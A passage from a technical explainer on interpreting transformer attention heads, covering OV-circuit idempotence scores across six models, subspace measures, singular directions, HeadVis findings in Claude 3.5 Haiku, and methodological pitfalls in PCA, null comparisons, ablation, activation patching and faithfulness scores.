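$$T^2 = O\,(V^{\top}O)\,V^{\top}$$

The matrix in the middle, $V^{\top}O$, is small: 64 by 64 in a head with 64 dimensions. It describes what the head would read if its own output were its input. If $O$ and $V$ have full rank, $T^2 = \alpha T$ holds exactly when $V^{\top}O = \alpha I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. The head would then read back each direction it writes, scaled by $\alpha$ and not mixed with the others. It would therefore multiply any vector in its output subspace by $\alpha$, whatever the vector's source.

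The table applies the score to maps of a plane to itself.

| Map | Applied twice | Score | Best-fitting α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Identity | 1 | 1 |
| Full sign reversal | Identity | 1 | −1 |
| Reflection, (a, b) to (a, −b) | Identity | 0 | 0 |
| Rotation by 30° | Rotation by 60° | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Rotation by 90° | Full sign reversal | 0 | 0 |

The reflection scores 0 because it keeps one direction and reverses the other, so no single scaling factor fits both. A rotation's score is the squared cosine of its angle, which reaches 0.9 only within about 18 degrees of 0 or 180. A survey of high scores would therefore miss an OV map that turned a plane by 45 degrees. It would also miss the twist in Haiku, because that is in the QK circuit.

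A map of rank one passes without effort. Such a map reads one direction $v$ and writes one direction $o$, so $T = ov^{\top}$ and

$$T^2 = o\,(v^{\top}o)\,v^{\top} = (v\cdot o)\,T$$

For example, with $v = (3, 1)$ and $o = (1, 2)$, $T^2$ is exactly $5T$. Any other pair also scores 1 unless the two directions are perpendicular, in which case $T^2$ is zero and the score is undefined. A high score is therefore only interesting in a head that uses many of its dimensions.

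If $T^2 = \alpha T$ holds exactly, then every eigenvalue of $T$ must also be 0 or $\alpha$. This is a stricter condition on the eigenvalues than the 2021 test, which concerned only their signs. However, it doesn't test for copying, because $\alpha$ can be negative and $T$ maps the residual stream to itself, with no tokens involved.

### A survey of six models

Feng and Li computed the score for all 15,936 heads in six models and counted those at 0.9 or above.

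| Model | Heads | Median score | Heads at 0.9 or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 1,024 | 0.49 | 72 (7.03%) |
| Qwen3-4B | 1,152 | 0.28 | 67 (5.82%) |
| Mistral-7B | 1,024 | 0.32 | 72 (7.03%) |
| OLMo-2-13B | 1,600 | 0.53 | 128 (8.00%) |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 5,120 | 0.27 | 204 (3.98%) |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 6,016 | 0.28 | 338 (5.62%) |

The scores decline continuously across heads, so the 0.9 threshold that selects these 881 is a convention, not a boundary between two kinds of head. At that threshold, what remains of $T^2$ after subtracting the best-fitting multiple of $T$ can still be 32% as large as $T^2$.

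As a control, they paired each head's $O$ with the $V$ of another head in the same layer. No mismatched pair reached even 0.75, the lowest threshold they tried, and the median score in every model fell to around 0.0001. Both matrices still come from the trained model, and their product has no higher rank than a matched pair's, so low rank doesn't explain the matched pairs' high scores.

This control is easy to beat, though. For a head with 128 dimensions, $V^{\top}O$ has 16,384 entries, and the multiples of the identity span only one of those 16,384 dimensions. Two unrelated matrices should therefore score about 1/16,384, or 0.00006, which is roughly what the mismatched pairs score. Almost any consistent relation between a head's two matrices would score higher, and the medians in the table show that the typical head scores much higher. So most heads have some relation of this kind between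 what they read and write, and a small minority have a strong one.

The score doesn't measure size, so it could also be high for a map that gives almost nothing when applied a second time. But in 880 of the 881 high-scoring heads, $T^2$ is larger relative to $T$ than in the median head of the same model.

In the three largest models, from 13 to 235 billion parameters, 69–76% of the high-scoring heads have a negative $\alpha$. These heads reverse whatever lies in their output subspace. If such a head attended to its own position, it would partly cancel what earlier layers had written there, which is the kind of deletion that Elhage and colleagues suspected in 2021. If it attended to an earlier position, it would write a reversed copy of that position's content to its own position, which would cancel nothing unless the same content was already there. The value of $\alpha$ is the same in both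 cases, so we can't distinguish them from the OV weights alone.

### Scrambling the orientation

One possible reason the pairing of $O$ and $V$ produces a high score is the angle between the subspace a head reads from and the one it writes to. Two subspaces have a series of these angles, called principal angles. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other, the second is the smallest angle between directions perpendicular to that first pair, and so on.

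Feng and Li separate these angles from the rest of the map. They write

$$T = Q_O K Q_V^{\top}, \qquad T^2 = Q_O\,(KDK)\,Q_V^{\top}$$

where $Q_V$ and $Q_O$ hold perpendicular directions for the reading and writing subspaces, and $D$ holds the cosines of the principal angles. Imagine two sheets of paper tilted against each other, with a drawing on one that someone transfers to the other. $D$ describes the tilt. $K$ describes how the drawing turns, flips and stretches on the way.

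They then scrambled $K$ by shuffling its rows and columns and flipping signs at random. This doesn't change the amounts of stretching, either subspace, or any of the angles between the subspaces. But in two dimensions it can turn the identity into a reflection, which lowers the score from 1 to 0.

They scrambled each head's map eight times, for 7,304 heads in nine models. The median score fell from 0.336 to 0.0001. The trained version scored higher than the scrambled one in 98.6% of heads, and this proportion barely changed without the 510 heads that scored 0.9 or above. None of the 58,432 scrambled maps reached 0.85. A rank-one map stays rank one when scrambled and would keep its perfect score, so the high scores in these models don't come from heads that use only one dimension. Scrambling is a stronger test than swapping in the wrong $V$ because it changes only one property of the map.

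The two researchers also searched for orientations of $K$ that would maximize a head's score. In a sample chosen without regard to score, the median head in each of 268 layers could reach more than 0.8, including in 82 layers where no trained head reaches 0.9. But of the 291 sampled heads that could reach 0.9, 87% had not. In OLMo-1B and Pythia-2.8B, the heads that later scored high were no more able to reach a high score at the start of training than the other heads in their layers. High scores are therefore possible almost everywhere, but training produces them in only a few heads, for reasons the study doesn't identify.

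Many newer models add a further consequence because several of their heads share one value matrix. If head $j$ satisfies the condition and head $i$ has the same $V$, then

$$T_iT_j = O_i\,(V^{\top}O_j)\,V^{\top} = \alpha_j T_i$$

When head $i$ is applied to head $j$'s output, it writes what it would have written from the original input, multiplied by head $j$'s $\alpha$. In 1,458 such pairs from seven models, the multiple implied by head $j$ alone accounted for 91–94% of the typical product. The two heads in a pair could still write in quite different directions, so they weren't duplicates.

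### From weights to activations

The products $T^2$ and $T_iT_j$ are ways to describe heads, but no model computes them as it processes text. All the heads in a layer read the residual stream before any of them writes to it, so a head never receives its own output or that of another head in its layer.

The description could still fail for the vectors that a head actually handles, which occupy only some of the directions in the stream. To test this, Feng and Li ran four models on four 256-token passages. They took the outputs of 542 heads, half with high scores and half with low ones from the same layers, and applied each head's map to its own output. The median squared cosine between the output and the result was 0.84 to 0.89 for high-scoring heads, depending on the model, and about 0.01 for low-scoring heads. With the wrong $V$, it was below 0.001.

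The regularity therefore holds on ordinary text as well as in the weights. But the two researchers didn't change anything inside the models while running them, and they say their results don't establish that any prediction depends on the regularity. Testing this would require disturbing the regularity in a working model while tracking side effects on attention, normalisation and later layers.

### Comparing the subspaces of different heads

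Principal angles can also relate one head to another. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, add up the squared cosines of the angles between two heads' subspaces:

$$\mathrm{PK}=\sum_i \cos^2\theta_i$$

In GPT-2 Small, each head has 64 dimensions and the residual stream has 768. The projection kernel between two head subspaces is 64 if they are identical, 0 if they are perpendicular, and $64^2/768$, or about 5.3, on average if they are random. A high value between the subspace one head writes to and the subspace a later head reads its queries from suggests that the later head can use the earlier head's output.

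Elhage and colleagues measured such connections by multiplying the two heads' matrices and taking the size of the product, which a few strongly stretched directions can dominate. Yamagiwa and colleagues compared this measure with the projection kernel on 36 of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads that have known roles, mostly from indirect object identification. They ranked pairs of heads by each measure and checked whether these 36 heads appeared near the top. The projection kernel averaged 0.40 and the older measure 0.27, while a random ranking would score around 0.25. For connections through the value matrix, however, the projection kernel scored 0.29, and another way of comparing matrices scored 0.43.

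The scrambling experiment scrambles a head's $K$ but keeps its reading and writing subspaces, so the projection kernel between those subspaces and any other head's stays exactly the same, even when scaled idempotence disappears. The kernel measures how much two heads' subspaces overlap, but it doesn't measure what a head does to the vectors that pass through it.

Overlap can still point to heads worth studying. One head in GPT-2 Small, L4H7, was a hub with strong connections to many others. The team looked at its attention patterns on text and found that it attends almost entirely to the current token. They don't know yet whether this head is special, since several heads in early layers attend the same way.

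*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) extends this kind of survey to every head and neuron in six models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. The connections are at chance level before training, and the trained heads fall into groups. Most induction heads belong to one group, and removing that group destroys the model's ability to do induction. This is good evidence that a map made from weights can locate a working mechanism. However, as noted in the paper, the map shows which connections are possible, not how much the model uses them.

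Heads can also have similar attention patterns but move different information. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) found that, among heads that attend to the previous token, the subspaces their OV circuits read from overlap about as little as random ones. The subspaces they write to overlap slightly more. The paper calls these effects very weak, but they are a reason not to infer a shared OV transform from a shared attention pattern.

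### Splitting a head into directions

These measures all give a whole head one number or one position on a map, whereas singular value decomposition splits the head into parts. It expresses any matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices, each of which reads the input along one direction, scales it by a factor called a singular value, and writes the result along one direction. A head with 64 dimensions has up to 64 of these parts in each of its OV and QK circuits. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) reports that the features a head uses tend to lie along the singular directions of its QK matrix, so these directions are a convenient place to look.

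In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) tested how many directions GPT-2 Small needs for a task. They gave every direction an adjustable weight between 0 and 1 and trained these weights to keep the model's predictions close to the original with as few directions as possible. For indirect object identification, they kept about 9% of the directions. The reduced model made the same prediction as the full one 77% of the time, and its accuracy was 70%, compared with 79% for the full model. On a task that involves predicting a larger number, they kept about 5%, and the predictions matched only 33% of the time. A small set of directions therefore reproduces the model's predictions much better on some tasks than on others.

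Directions within a single head can have different functions. Head 6 in layer 9 is known for copying names in indirect object identification. Its seventh direction separates names from actions, with average activations of +3.5 for names and −4.4 for actions, while its first responds mainly to the first token of any text. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026), which uses a language model to label singular directions, describes a head that seems to be about Halloween but also has directions for locating positions. Many other directions got no usable label.

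These directions aren't always well defined. If two singular values are equal, we can rotate their directions together and get an equally valid decomposition. If they are nearly equal, a small change in the weights can rotate the directions a long way. When a head projects vectors orthogonally onto a subspace and scales them all by the same factor, its nonzero singular values are all equal, so the weights determine the subspace but not the individual directions within it.

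In *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, Elhelo and Geva (2024) estimate from the parameters how strongly each head in six models implements each of 20 chosen operations. These estimates correlate with what the heads output when the models run, and Elhelo and Geva found evidence that the heads affect the models' predictions. They can also infer a given head's main operation, and human judges found the descriptions plausible for most heads.

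### Same copying, looser matching

Induction is the clearest case of one OV behaviour that recurs in many heads. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) present an Anthropic tool for examining heads over a wide range of text and use it on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They find induction heads throughout the model's layers. The early ones often match exact tokens, but the matching is looser in the middle layers. Some heads match opposites, words across languages, or the first items of two lists.

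One of these heads works on rhymes. In a poem, it attends from the end of "gleam" to the line break that followed "dream". In the team's QK attributions, the strongest pair of features matched one "ee" sound at a line end with another. As in literal induction, the head's output came mainly from reading a line break and raising the probability of another. The looseness in this head is therefore entirely in the QK circuit, so a survey of OV weights would have grouped it with heads that copy literally.

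Luger and colleagues also used the tool to find a sign reversal in a QK circuit. In the residual stream, a country and its cities point in somewhat similar directions, with an average cosine of +0.17 after subtracting the overall averages. After one head's query and key matrices act on them, the average is −0.47, while for cities in other countries it is about zero. The head should therefore attend more from a country to foreign cities than to its own. The team tested this with 185 sentences that each listed five cities as being in a country, one of them wrongly. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended most from the country to the foreign city.

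### When a head acts, and what for

On ordinary text, the same head is much harder to interpret. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, it attended strongly from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in "a real laugh". When the team replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention fell from 0.87 to 0.08, so the reversal applied here too. An earlier head had attended from "a" to the name of a Zambian charity and written Zambian features at the position of "a". The later head's weights were unchanged, and it attended to "a" only because of those features.

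A head that applies a transform can also have other behaviours. One of the heads that measure line width in Haiku also joins the parts of long words that the tokenizer has split, and attends from "776" to "1" in the year 1776. Luger and colleagues found these extra behaviours by looking at text, and the head's activations formed three separate clusters that matched the three behaviours. When they then tried one year after another in a fixed prompt, they found that the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986, a limit they had not been able to see in the attention patterns or the features.

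## Testing a geometric pattern inside one model

A plot of a head's inputs, or a score computed from its weights, can suggest that the head rotates one set of vectors onto another. Researchers then have to rule out other explanations. The plotting method may turn any smooth data into a curve, the control may be too easy to beat, the intervention may activate a part of the network that is normally idle, or the score may depend on small choices in how they computed it.

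### Curves from any smooth sequence

The plots of Haiku's character counts came from principal component analysis (PCA), which ranks perpendicular directions by how much the vectors vary along them. If neighbouring vectors in a sequence are similar, the components tend to be wave-shaped, whatever the sequence represents.

A random walk shows how little structure this takes. Start at the origin of a space with very many dimensions and take 150 steps, each in a new random direction. If $t$ runs from 0 to 1 along the walk, the $k$-th principal component closely follows $\cos(k\pi t)$, and its share of the variance is about

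$$\frac{6}{\pi^2k^2}$$

This gives 61% for the first component, 15% for the second and 91% for the first six together. Six dimensions captured 95% of the variance of Haiku's average count vectors, which is close to the walk's 91%, so the 95% alone is weak evidence of anything more than a gradual change. A plot of the walk's first two components also looks meaningful, because the points fall on a parabola. This follows from the identity $\cos(2\pi t)=2\cos^2(\pi t)-1$.

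Statisticians call this shape a horseshoe. Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008), in *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, studied it in the votes of the US House of Representatives in 2005. They measured the distance between each pair of 401 members by how often the two disagreed across 669 votes. After compressing the large distances, they mapped the members into three dimensions and got two horseshoes, one for each party. They proved that members spaced evenly along a straight line produce this pattern when the method has accurate distances only for near neighbours. A horseshoe is therefore good evidence that the data have an order, such as left to right in politics, but it doesn't show that political opinion itself is curved.

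Neuroscientists have the same problem. In *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, Dyer and Kording (2023) discuss Shinn's work on "phantom oscillations", waves that PCA finds in smooth or slightly shifted signals that don't oscillate. They add that jPCA, a variant that looks for rotations, has found rotations in data that contain none.

An appendix to *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* shows how shifts produce an extra component. Suppose every neuron responds with the same bump $z(t)$, but neuron $i$ has its own strength $a_i$ and a small time shift $\tau_i$. Then

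$$y_i(t)=a_i\,z(t+\tau_i)\approx a_i\,z(t)+a_i\tau_i\,z'(t)$$

One component describes all the neurons when there are no shifts, but shifts add a second component shaped like the bump's slope, which rises and then falls like a wave. In the neuroscience data, the shifts arise partly because researchers pool recordings from different sessions. They can read all of a language model's activations in one run, so any shifts there come from the model itself, but the extra component still needn't be a separate mechanism.

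*From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024) explains how to recognise phantom oscillations, in which each component has its own frequency and slower waves explain more variance. It argues that the vectors for proton numbers in a network trained on nuclear physics data have more structure than this, including a split between odd and even numbers.

Matching the phantom pattern doesn't make a curve meaningless, however. Karkada and colleagues derive very similar waves for representations that models really learn from text. For a quantity that repeats, such as the month, they predict that the wave with frequency $k$ has an amplitude of

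$$a=\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma}{1+\sigma^2k^2}}$$

where $\sigma$ describes how quickly two words stop appearing together as the distance between them grows. For fast waves, the variance $a^2$ falls in proportion to $1/k^2$, just as it does in the random walk. So neither the waves nor their shrinking sizes can tell us whether a curve matters to the model.

It is more useful to check whether a rotation could slide the curve along itself. Rotations preserve lengths, so every point on the curve would have to be equally far from the centre of rotation. The curve would also need matched pairs of waves, a sine and a cosine with the same frequency and amplitude. The random walk meets neither condition, because its ends are about twice as far from its centre as its middle is, and it has only one wave per frequency. Haiku's curve comes closer to meeting them because it is nearly made of Fourier waves. If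 researchers fit a rotation to the points instead of taking it from a head's weights, they should fit it on some counts and test it on others, because in a space with more dimensions than points, some matrix will usually map any set of points onto any other.

### Class averages and single tokens

The points on such plots are often averages over many tokens. Averaging removes the variation among tokens with the same count, so a small effect can look like the main one.

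Suppose the average vectors for different counts have a variance of 1, and tokens with the same count have a variance of 100 around their average, spread over many directions. The count then explains 1/101, or about 1%, of the variation among single tokens. If we average 1,000 tokens for each count, the variance unrelated to the count falls to 100/1,000, or 0.1, and the count explains 1/1.1, or 91%, of the variation among the averages. A plot of the averages therefore shows a nearly clean curve even though the individual tokens form a cloud.

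Both plots are correct, but a head processes individual tokens. It can still use a signal that makes up 1% of the variance if its matrices pick out the right directions. We can't tell from the plot of averages whether it does.

Averaging can also merge separate groups. If tokens 40 characters into a line occupy one place in short lines and another in long lines, their average lies between the two, where there may be no tokens. This could plausibly happen in Haiku, because three of its count features cover a similar range of counts but respond differently to line width.

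To check for both problems, researchers can project individual new tokens into the subspace they found from the averages. They can then compare the spread of tokens with the same count to the gap between neighbouring counts, and measure how often the nearest point on the curve gives the right count. The Haiku study tested its line-breaking plane on real data in a similar way.

### Comparisons that are too easy to beat

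A null comparison shows what the same analysis would find if the proposed pattern didn't exist. It has to destroy the pattern while keeping everything else that could produce the result.

*Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) uses different nulls for different measures. For the accuracy of a linear classifier in separating groups of conditions, the paper shuffles the class labels and repeats the analysis on the same vectors. For two other measures, which concern whether directions are consistent across conditions, it shuffles the dimensions separately within each of eight conditions. Each dimension keeps its set of values and the trials stay intact, but directions no longer line up across conditions.

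Shuffled labels are a poor null for the shape of a count curve. Shuffling destroys the order of the counts, so any sequence that changes gradually would score better than shuffled labels. To test the shape, researchers need a smooth null, such as a random walk with the same number of points. Shuffled labels work well for testing whether a probe is flexible enough to fit arbitrary labels.

| Comparison | What it keeps | Explanation it can rule out |
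|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | The vectors | The probe can fit any labels |
| Random walk | Order and smoothness | Any gradual change gives this shape |
| Random subspace of equal variance | The amount of activity removed | Any removal of this size does the damage |
| Other heads in the layer | Input and depth | Any head would give this result |

The third row specifies "equal variance" because a random six-dimensional subspace of a stream with 4,096 dimensions holds, on average, only 6/4,096, or 0.15%, of the variance. A subspace chosen because vectors vary along it holds much more, so removing it would usually do more damage even if it had nothing to do with counting. For the last row, comparing the head with one other head is better than no comparison, but ranking all the heads in the layer is better still. The mismatched pairs of weights in the survey of six models were easy to beat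 for a related reason.

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, by Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, re-examines two papers on how models represent categories and shows what can happen without suitable nulls. According to those two papers, the vector for a broad category such as "animal" is perpendicular to the difference between "mammal" and "animal", and the members of a category form the corners of a polytope, a many-dimensional version of a polygon. The evidence came from Gemma-2B, after a "whitening" transformation that removes correlations between the dimensions of the token vectors.

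Golechha and colleagues ran the original code on other categories. The directions for joy and sadness were nearly perpendicular, although we might expect opposites to point in opposite directions. Categories of about a hundred unrelated objects each had the same geometry, and so did animal categories in an untrained matrix of random numbers.

A small example shows why. Take six tokens with perpendicular vectors of length one, and declare that the first three, $a$, $b$ and $c$, form a category. Let the category's vector be their average, $m=(a+b+c)/3$. Then

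$$m\cdot(a-m)=\tfrac13-\tfrac13=0$$

The relation holds for any three tokens. Real models have more tokens than dimensions, so whitening can't make all the vectors exactly perpendicular. But the cosine between two random vectors in $n$ dimensions averages 0 and typically has a size of $1/\sqrt n$, which is about 0.02 in Gemma-2B's 2,048 dimensions.

In the Haiku study, the vectors for characters remaining and for the next token's length lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces. This arrangement is useful for line-breaking, but it's not good evidence that training produced it for this purpose, because two small, unrelated subspaces of a wide residual stream would usually be nearly perpendicular anyway.

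### Zero, mean and resample ablation

A pattern that passes these checks may still have no effect on the model's output. To find out, researchers replace an activation and check whether the output changes. The replacement can be zero (zero ablation), the activation's average over some set of texts (mean ablation), or its value on another text (resample ablation).

Zero ablation, mean ablation and resampling can have very different effects on a curved representation. Suppose a model places a count on a circle of radius 1 centred at (3, 0), and the current token is at (4, 0). Zero ablation moves it to (0, 0), far outside the circle. Mean ablation moves it to the centre, (3, 0), where there are no tokens either. Resampling moves it to another point on the circle, such as (3, 1), which occurs often in the model's normal operation. But this point represents a specific wrong count, so it pushes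 the model towards a specific wrong answer. Researchers therefore need to repeat the test with many replacements.

Averaging the activations first also gives a different answer from averaging the results for each text, because softmax isn't linear. Suppose a head can attend to only two positions, a newline and one other, and the newline's score is 4 higher in half of the texts and equal in the rest. The newline's attention weight is then 0.98 in the first half and 0.50 in the second, for an average of 0.74. If we average the scores first, the newline's score is 2 higher and its weight is 0.88.

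The replacement also determines which part of a task the test covers. In indirect object identification, the model has to work out that a name comes next and then which name. Zero ablation removes both pieces of information, while mean ablation over similar sentences keeps the information that a name comes next, since every sentence calls for one.

An ablation can also miss a component that matters. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, cite McGrath and colleagues, who found later components that normally do little but take over when someone removes an earlier one. The change in output then understates how much the removed component mattered.

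### Switching on a dormant pathway

Makelov and colleagues mainly study the opposite error, in which an intervention works but doesn't reveal how the model normally produces its output. It arises when researchers patch one direction of an activation instead of the whole. If $v$ is a direction of length one, patching from text A into text B gives

$$\text{act}_B^{\text{new}}=\text{act}_B+(v\cdot\text{act}_A-v\cdot\text{act}_B)\,v$$

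Their example is a network with three hidden units that returns its input. It turns an input $x$ into the hidden vector $(x,0,x)$, multiplies the three units by 0, 2 and 1, and adds the results to get the output. The first unit carries the input but has no effect on the output, the second could affect the output but is always zero, and only the third passes the input to the output. The table shows the result of patching from an input of 5 into an input of 1.

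| Patched direction | Hidden vector | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First unit | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second unit | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| First and second combined, $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

Patching along the combined direction works as well as patching the third unit. The first unit's value differs between the two inputs, and the patch uses this difference to switch on the second unit, which the network itself never uses. Someone who saw only the output could conclude that the network stores its input along this direction.

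The team found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. In indirect object identification, heads in layers 7 and 8 write a signal about the position of the repeated name, and this signal determines which name the heads in layers 9 to 11 copy. The MLP in layer 8 lies between them, but earlier work had found no significant contribution from it. The team used distributed alignment search (DAS), a method that learns which part of an activation to patch. They trained a single direction in this MLP's hidden activations so that patching it would make the model output the wrong name. They then trained a direction in the residual stream at the same depth.

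They measured the model's preference for the correct name as a difference in logits, and calculated the percentage by which each patch reduced it. At 0% the preference doesn't change, at 100% it disappears on average, and above 100% the model prefers the wrong name. They also split each direction into a "row space" part, which can affect the output, and a "null space" part, which can't affect it directly.

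| What they patched | MLP layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Row-space part only | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Null-space part only | 0% | 13.9% |

In the MLP layer, removing the null-space part eliminates most of the effect, even though that part has no effect by itself, as we would expect from the toy network. In the residual stream, the row-space part works almost as well as the full direction. Makelov and colleagues confirmed the residual-stream direction with further experiments and consider it faithful to the model's computation. They suggest that patches in the residual stream are less prone to the illusion.

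The null space of the MLP layer's output matrix has at least 2,304 of 3,072 dimensions, which leaves plenty of room for such combinations. Attention heads have large null spaces too. A trained direction for "the count" could include parts of the stream that a boundary head's matrices discard, so it makes sense to repeat the patch with only the part those matrices keep.

### The dispute over the illusion

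Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to the word "illusion" and regard these cases as facts about how networks distribute information. An activation naturally varies in directions that the next component ignores, so a correct direction may well have a part in the null space.

They try the test on the toy network's third unit, which does pass the signal on. Its row-space part is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with this vector moves the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would classify the true direction as an illusion.

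However, the result depends on the vector's length. Makelov and colleagues describe a patch along the subspace spanned by the row-space part, which means rescaling that part to length one. Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that rescaling would make the problem worse, but in this example it removes the problem, because the rescaled patch gives exactly 5. It also gives 5 for the illusory direction, because a network with a single output has only one row-space direction. The toy network therefore can't show whether the test works, and the evidence has to come from larger models.

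The two teams disagree here about how to measure success. The MLP patch made GPT-2 choose the wrong name only 4.2% of the time. Wu and colleagues regard this as a failure to find anything, since their own work often reaches much higher rates and GPT-2 gets 91.6% of these sentences right. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually share a signal, so one can matter without changing the answer by itself. The average preference of 3.5 logits for the correct name means odds of about 33 to 1. A reduction of 46.7% lowers the odds to about 6.5 to 1, a large change even though the correct name usually stays ahead.

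Makelov and colleagues also concede that the distinction between true and illusory directions is artificial in their toy network, because rotating its hidden units swaps the two. In GPT-2, such a rotation would have to mix activations from different components, so the model's division into components limits which descriptions make sense. Their case for an illusion is therefore stronger in GPT-2 than in the toy network.

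### When a part has more effect than the whole

In both columns of the earlier table, the learned direction has a larger effect than the whole activation that contains it. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain this in general. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between two activations, and let $w$ be the gradient of the output, which gives the change in output for a small change in each dimension. Patching the whole activation then changes the output by about $w\cdot\Delta$. For perpendicular directions $d_1,d_2,\ldots$ that together cover the space,

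$$w\cdot\Delta=\sum_i (w\cdot d_i)(d_i\cdot\Delta)$$

The effects of the parts add up to the effect of the whole. With $w=(3,-1)$ and $\Delta=(1,1)$, the first dimension has an effect of 3 and the second has an effect of −1, so the whole has an effect of 2. The first dimension has a larger effect than the whole only because the second has a negative effect. In GPT-2's MLP layer, the same approximation implies that everything outside the learned direction has a combined effect of about 55 percentage points with the opposite sign.

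We can also calculate how large the effect of one direction could be before training it. For a single pair of texts, if $\theta$ is the angle between $w$ and $\Delta$ and is less than 90 degrees, the best direction exceeds the whole by a factor of

$$\frac12\left(1+\frac1{\cos\theta}\right)$$

This is 1.5 at 60 degrees and 3 at about 78 degrees, so a training procedure that keeps rewarding a larger effect can find one even if no direction isolates the concept.

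Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this with DAS. Using movie reviews in Qwen2.5-0.5B, they patched the last activation before the output. Patching a direction trained with cross-entropy, a standard loss that rewards a higher probability for the target answer, had three times the effect of patching the whole activation. Across six small models, this ratio ranged from 2.0 to 4.8. When they changed only the training objective, so that it targeted the effect of replacing the whole input, the results came close to that effect in 14 models. Inside the networks, patching directions trained with cross-entropy also had a larger effect than patching the whole activation at most of the places they examined, including places where patching the whole activation had no significant effect.

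This is a strong reason to report the effect of the whole activation alongside the effect of any learned part. It matters less for Haiku's count subspace, because the team found that subspace from average vectors and didn't train it to change the output.

### Faithfulness scores and ablation choices

Researchers often summarise their interventions in one faithfulness score, which measures how much of a behaviour remains when they keep a proposed circuit and ablate the rest of the model. "Interpretability in the Wild" reported that its circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small preserves 87% of the difference in logits between the two names in the prompt.

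In 2024, other researchers recalculated scores for this circuit and two more, and found that the results depended heavily on the method. The original team had described the circuit as heads and the connections between them, but tested it by ablating only the heads outside it. This left in place any connections among the remaining heads that weren't part of the circuit. When the researchers instead ablated the connections outside the circuit, the score rose to nearly 150%, meaning the isolated circuit preferred the correct name more strongly than the full model did.

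The score also depended on the number of texts averaged for the mean ablation. Averaging only about four texts reproduced the 87%, and larger samples gave higher scores. The researchers suspected that an average over a few texts still points towards particular wrong names. Scores also varied enormously between prompts, with some above 10,000%.

Such extreme values make the order of averaging and dividing important. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 2/2.05, or 98%. Dividing for each prompt first gives 75% and 1,000%, which average 538%.

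The second circuit completes documentation for Python functions in a tiny two-layer model. It chose the correct token 58% of the time, compared with 56% for the full model. This score fell sharply when the researchers restricted the circuit to the token positions in its description. The third circuit, in Pythia-2.8B, recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. Its score fell to zero when resampling replaced the mean ablation used in the original test. That doesn't refute the original claim, which was about where the model recalls the fact, not about the full circuit.

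Faithfulness scores can still be useful despite these results. If a circuit consists of connections at particular positions, the test should remove everything except those connections at those positions. Choosing between mean ablation and resampling is harder, because they test somewhat different tasks. Three search algorithms had seemed unreliable at finding the right circuits in tiny models with known programs in their weights. All three found them perfectly once the researchers used the same kind of ablation to define the correct circuit and to search for it.

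Another common score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of patches after which a network gives the answer that a proposed algorithm predicts. It can't exceed 100%, so it can hide the inflated effects that Tanyel and Ayvaz describe. Once a patch has changed the answer, pushing the logits further doesn't change the score.

### Identifiability and formal tests

Two different explanations can both score highly. An explanation is identifiable if the evidence singles it out. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) considers this problem for several approaches, including one in which researchers first propose an algorithm and then search for where the network implements it. According to the paper, the number of possible algorithms is vast, and researchers have tried only a few by hand. In practice, researchers also estimate interchange accuracy from a random sample of inputs, because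 testing every combination would take too long.

A single head's attention scores depend only on the product $W_Q^{\top}W_K$, so we can multiply $W_Q$ by any invertible matrix $S$, compensate in $W_K$ and get the same scores. (Many current models rotate queries and keys according to their positions, which limits the choice of $S$.) So we can't say whether a head rotates the queries one way or the keys the other way. Even the cosine between a query and a key can change. For example, if both are (1, 1), their dot product is 2 and their cosine is 1. If we double the query's first dimension and halve its second, then do the reverse to the key, they become (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2). Their dot product is still 2, but their cosine is now 0.47.

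A cosine near 1, like the one for Haiku's boundary head, therefore depends partly on how training happened to split the computation between the two matrices. The count at which a query scores highest against a given key is the same in every version, so it's a better basis for a test.

A formal test starts from a null hypothesis that the data could reject. For a circuit, the null hypothesis could be that the circuit preserves no more of the behaviour than the same number of randomly chosen connections. Suppose researchers draw 999 random sets and four of them score at least as high as the circuit. The p-value, the probability of a result at least this good if the null hypothesis is true, is (4 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.005.

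Rejecting this hypothesis shows that the circuit is better than chance, but not that it matches the full model. To show that it matches, researchers have to decide in advance how large a difference they would accept, then show that the real one is smaller. Failing to find a difference isn't enough, because the test may have used too few prompts. For example, if scores vary between prompts with a standard deviation of 60 percentage points, an average over 36 prompts has a standard error of 10 points. A reported score of 87% would then be compatible with a true average anywhere from about 67% to 107%. To show that every part of a circuit is necessary, researchers also have to test the circuit with each part removed in turn.

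### A worked test of one head

Suppose a team studies an open model with 32 heads in each layer. On text wrapped at 60 characters, they notice a head whose attention to the previous newline peaks when the current line reaches 54 characters. They suspect that the head applies a rotation that matches each line width to a character count six smaller.

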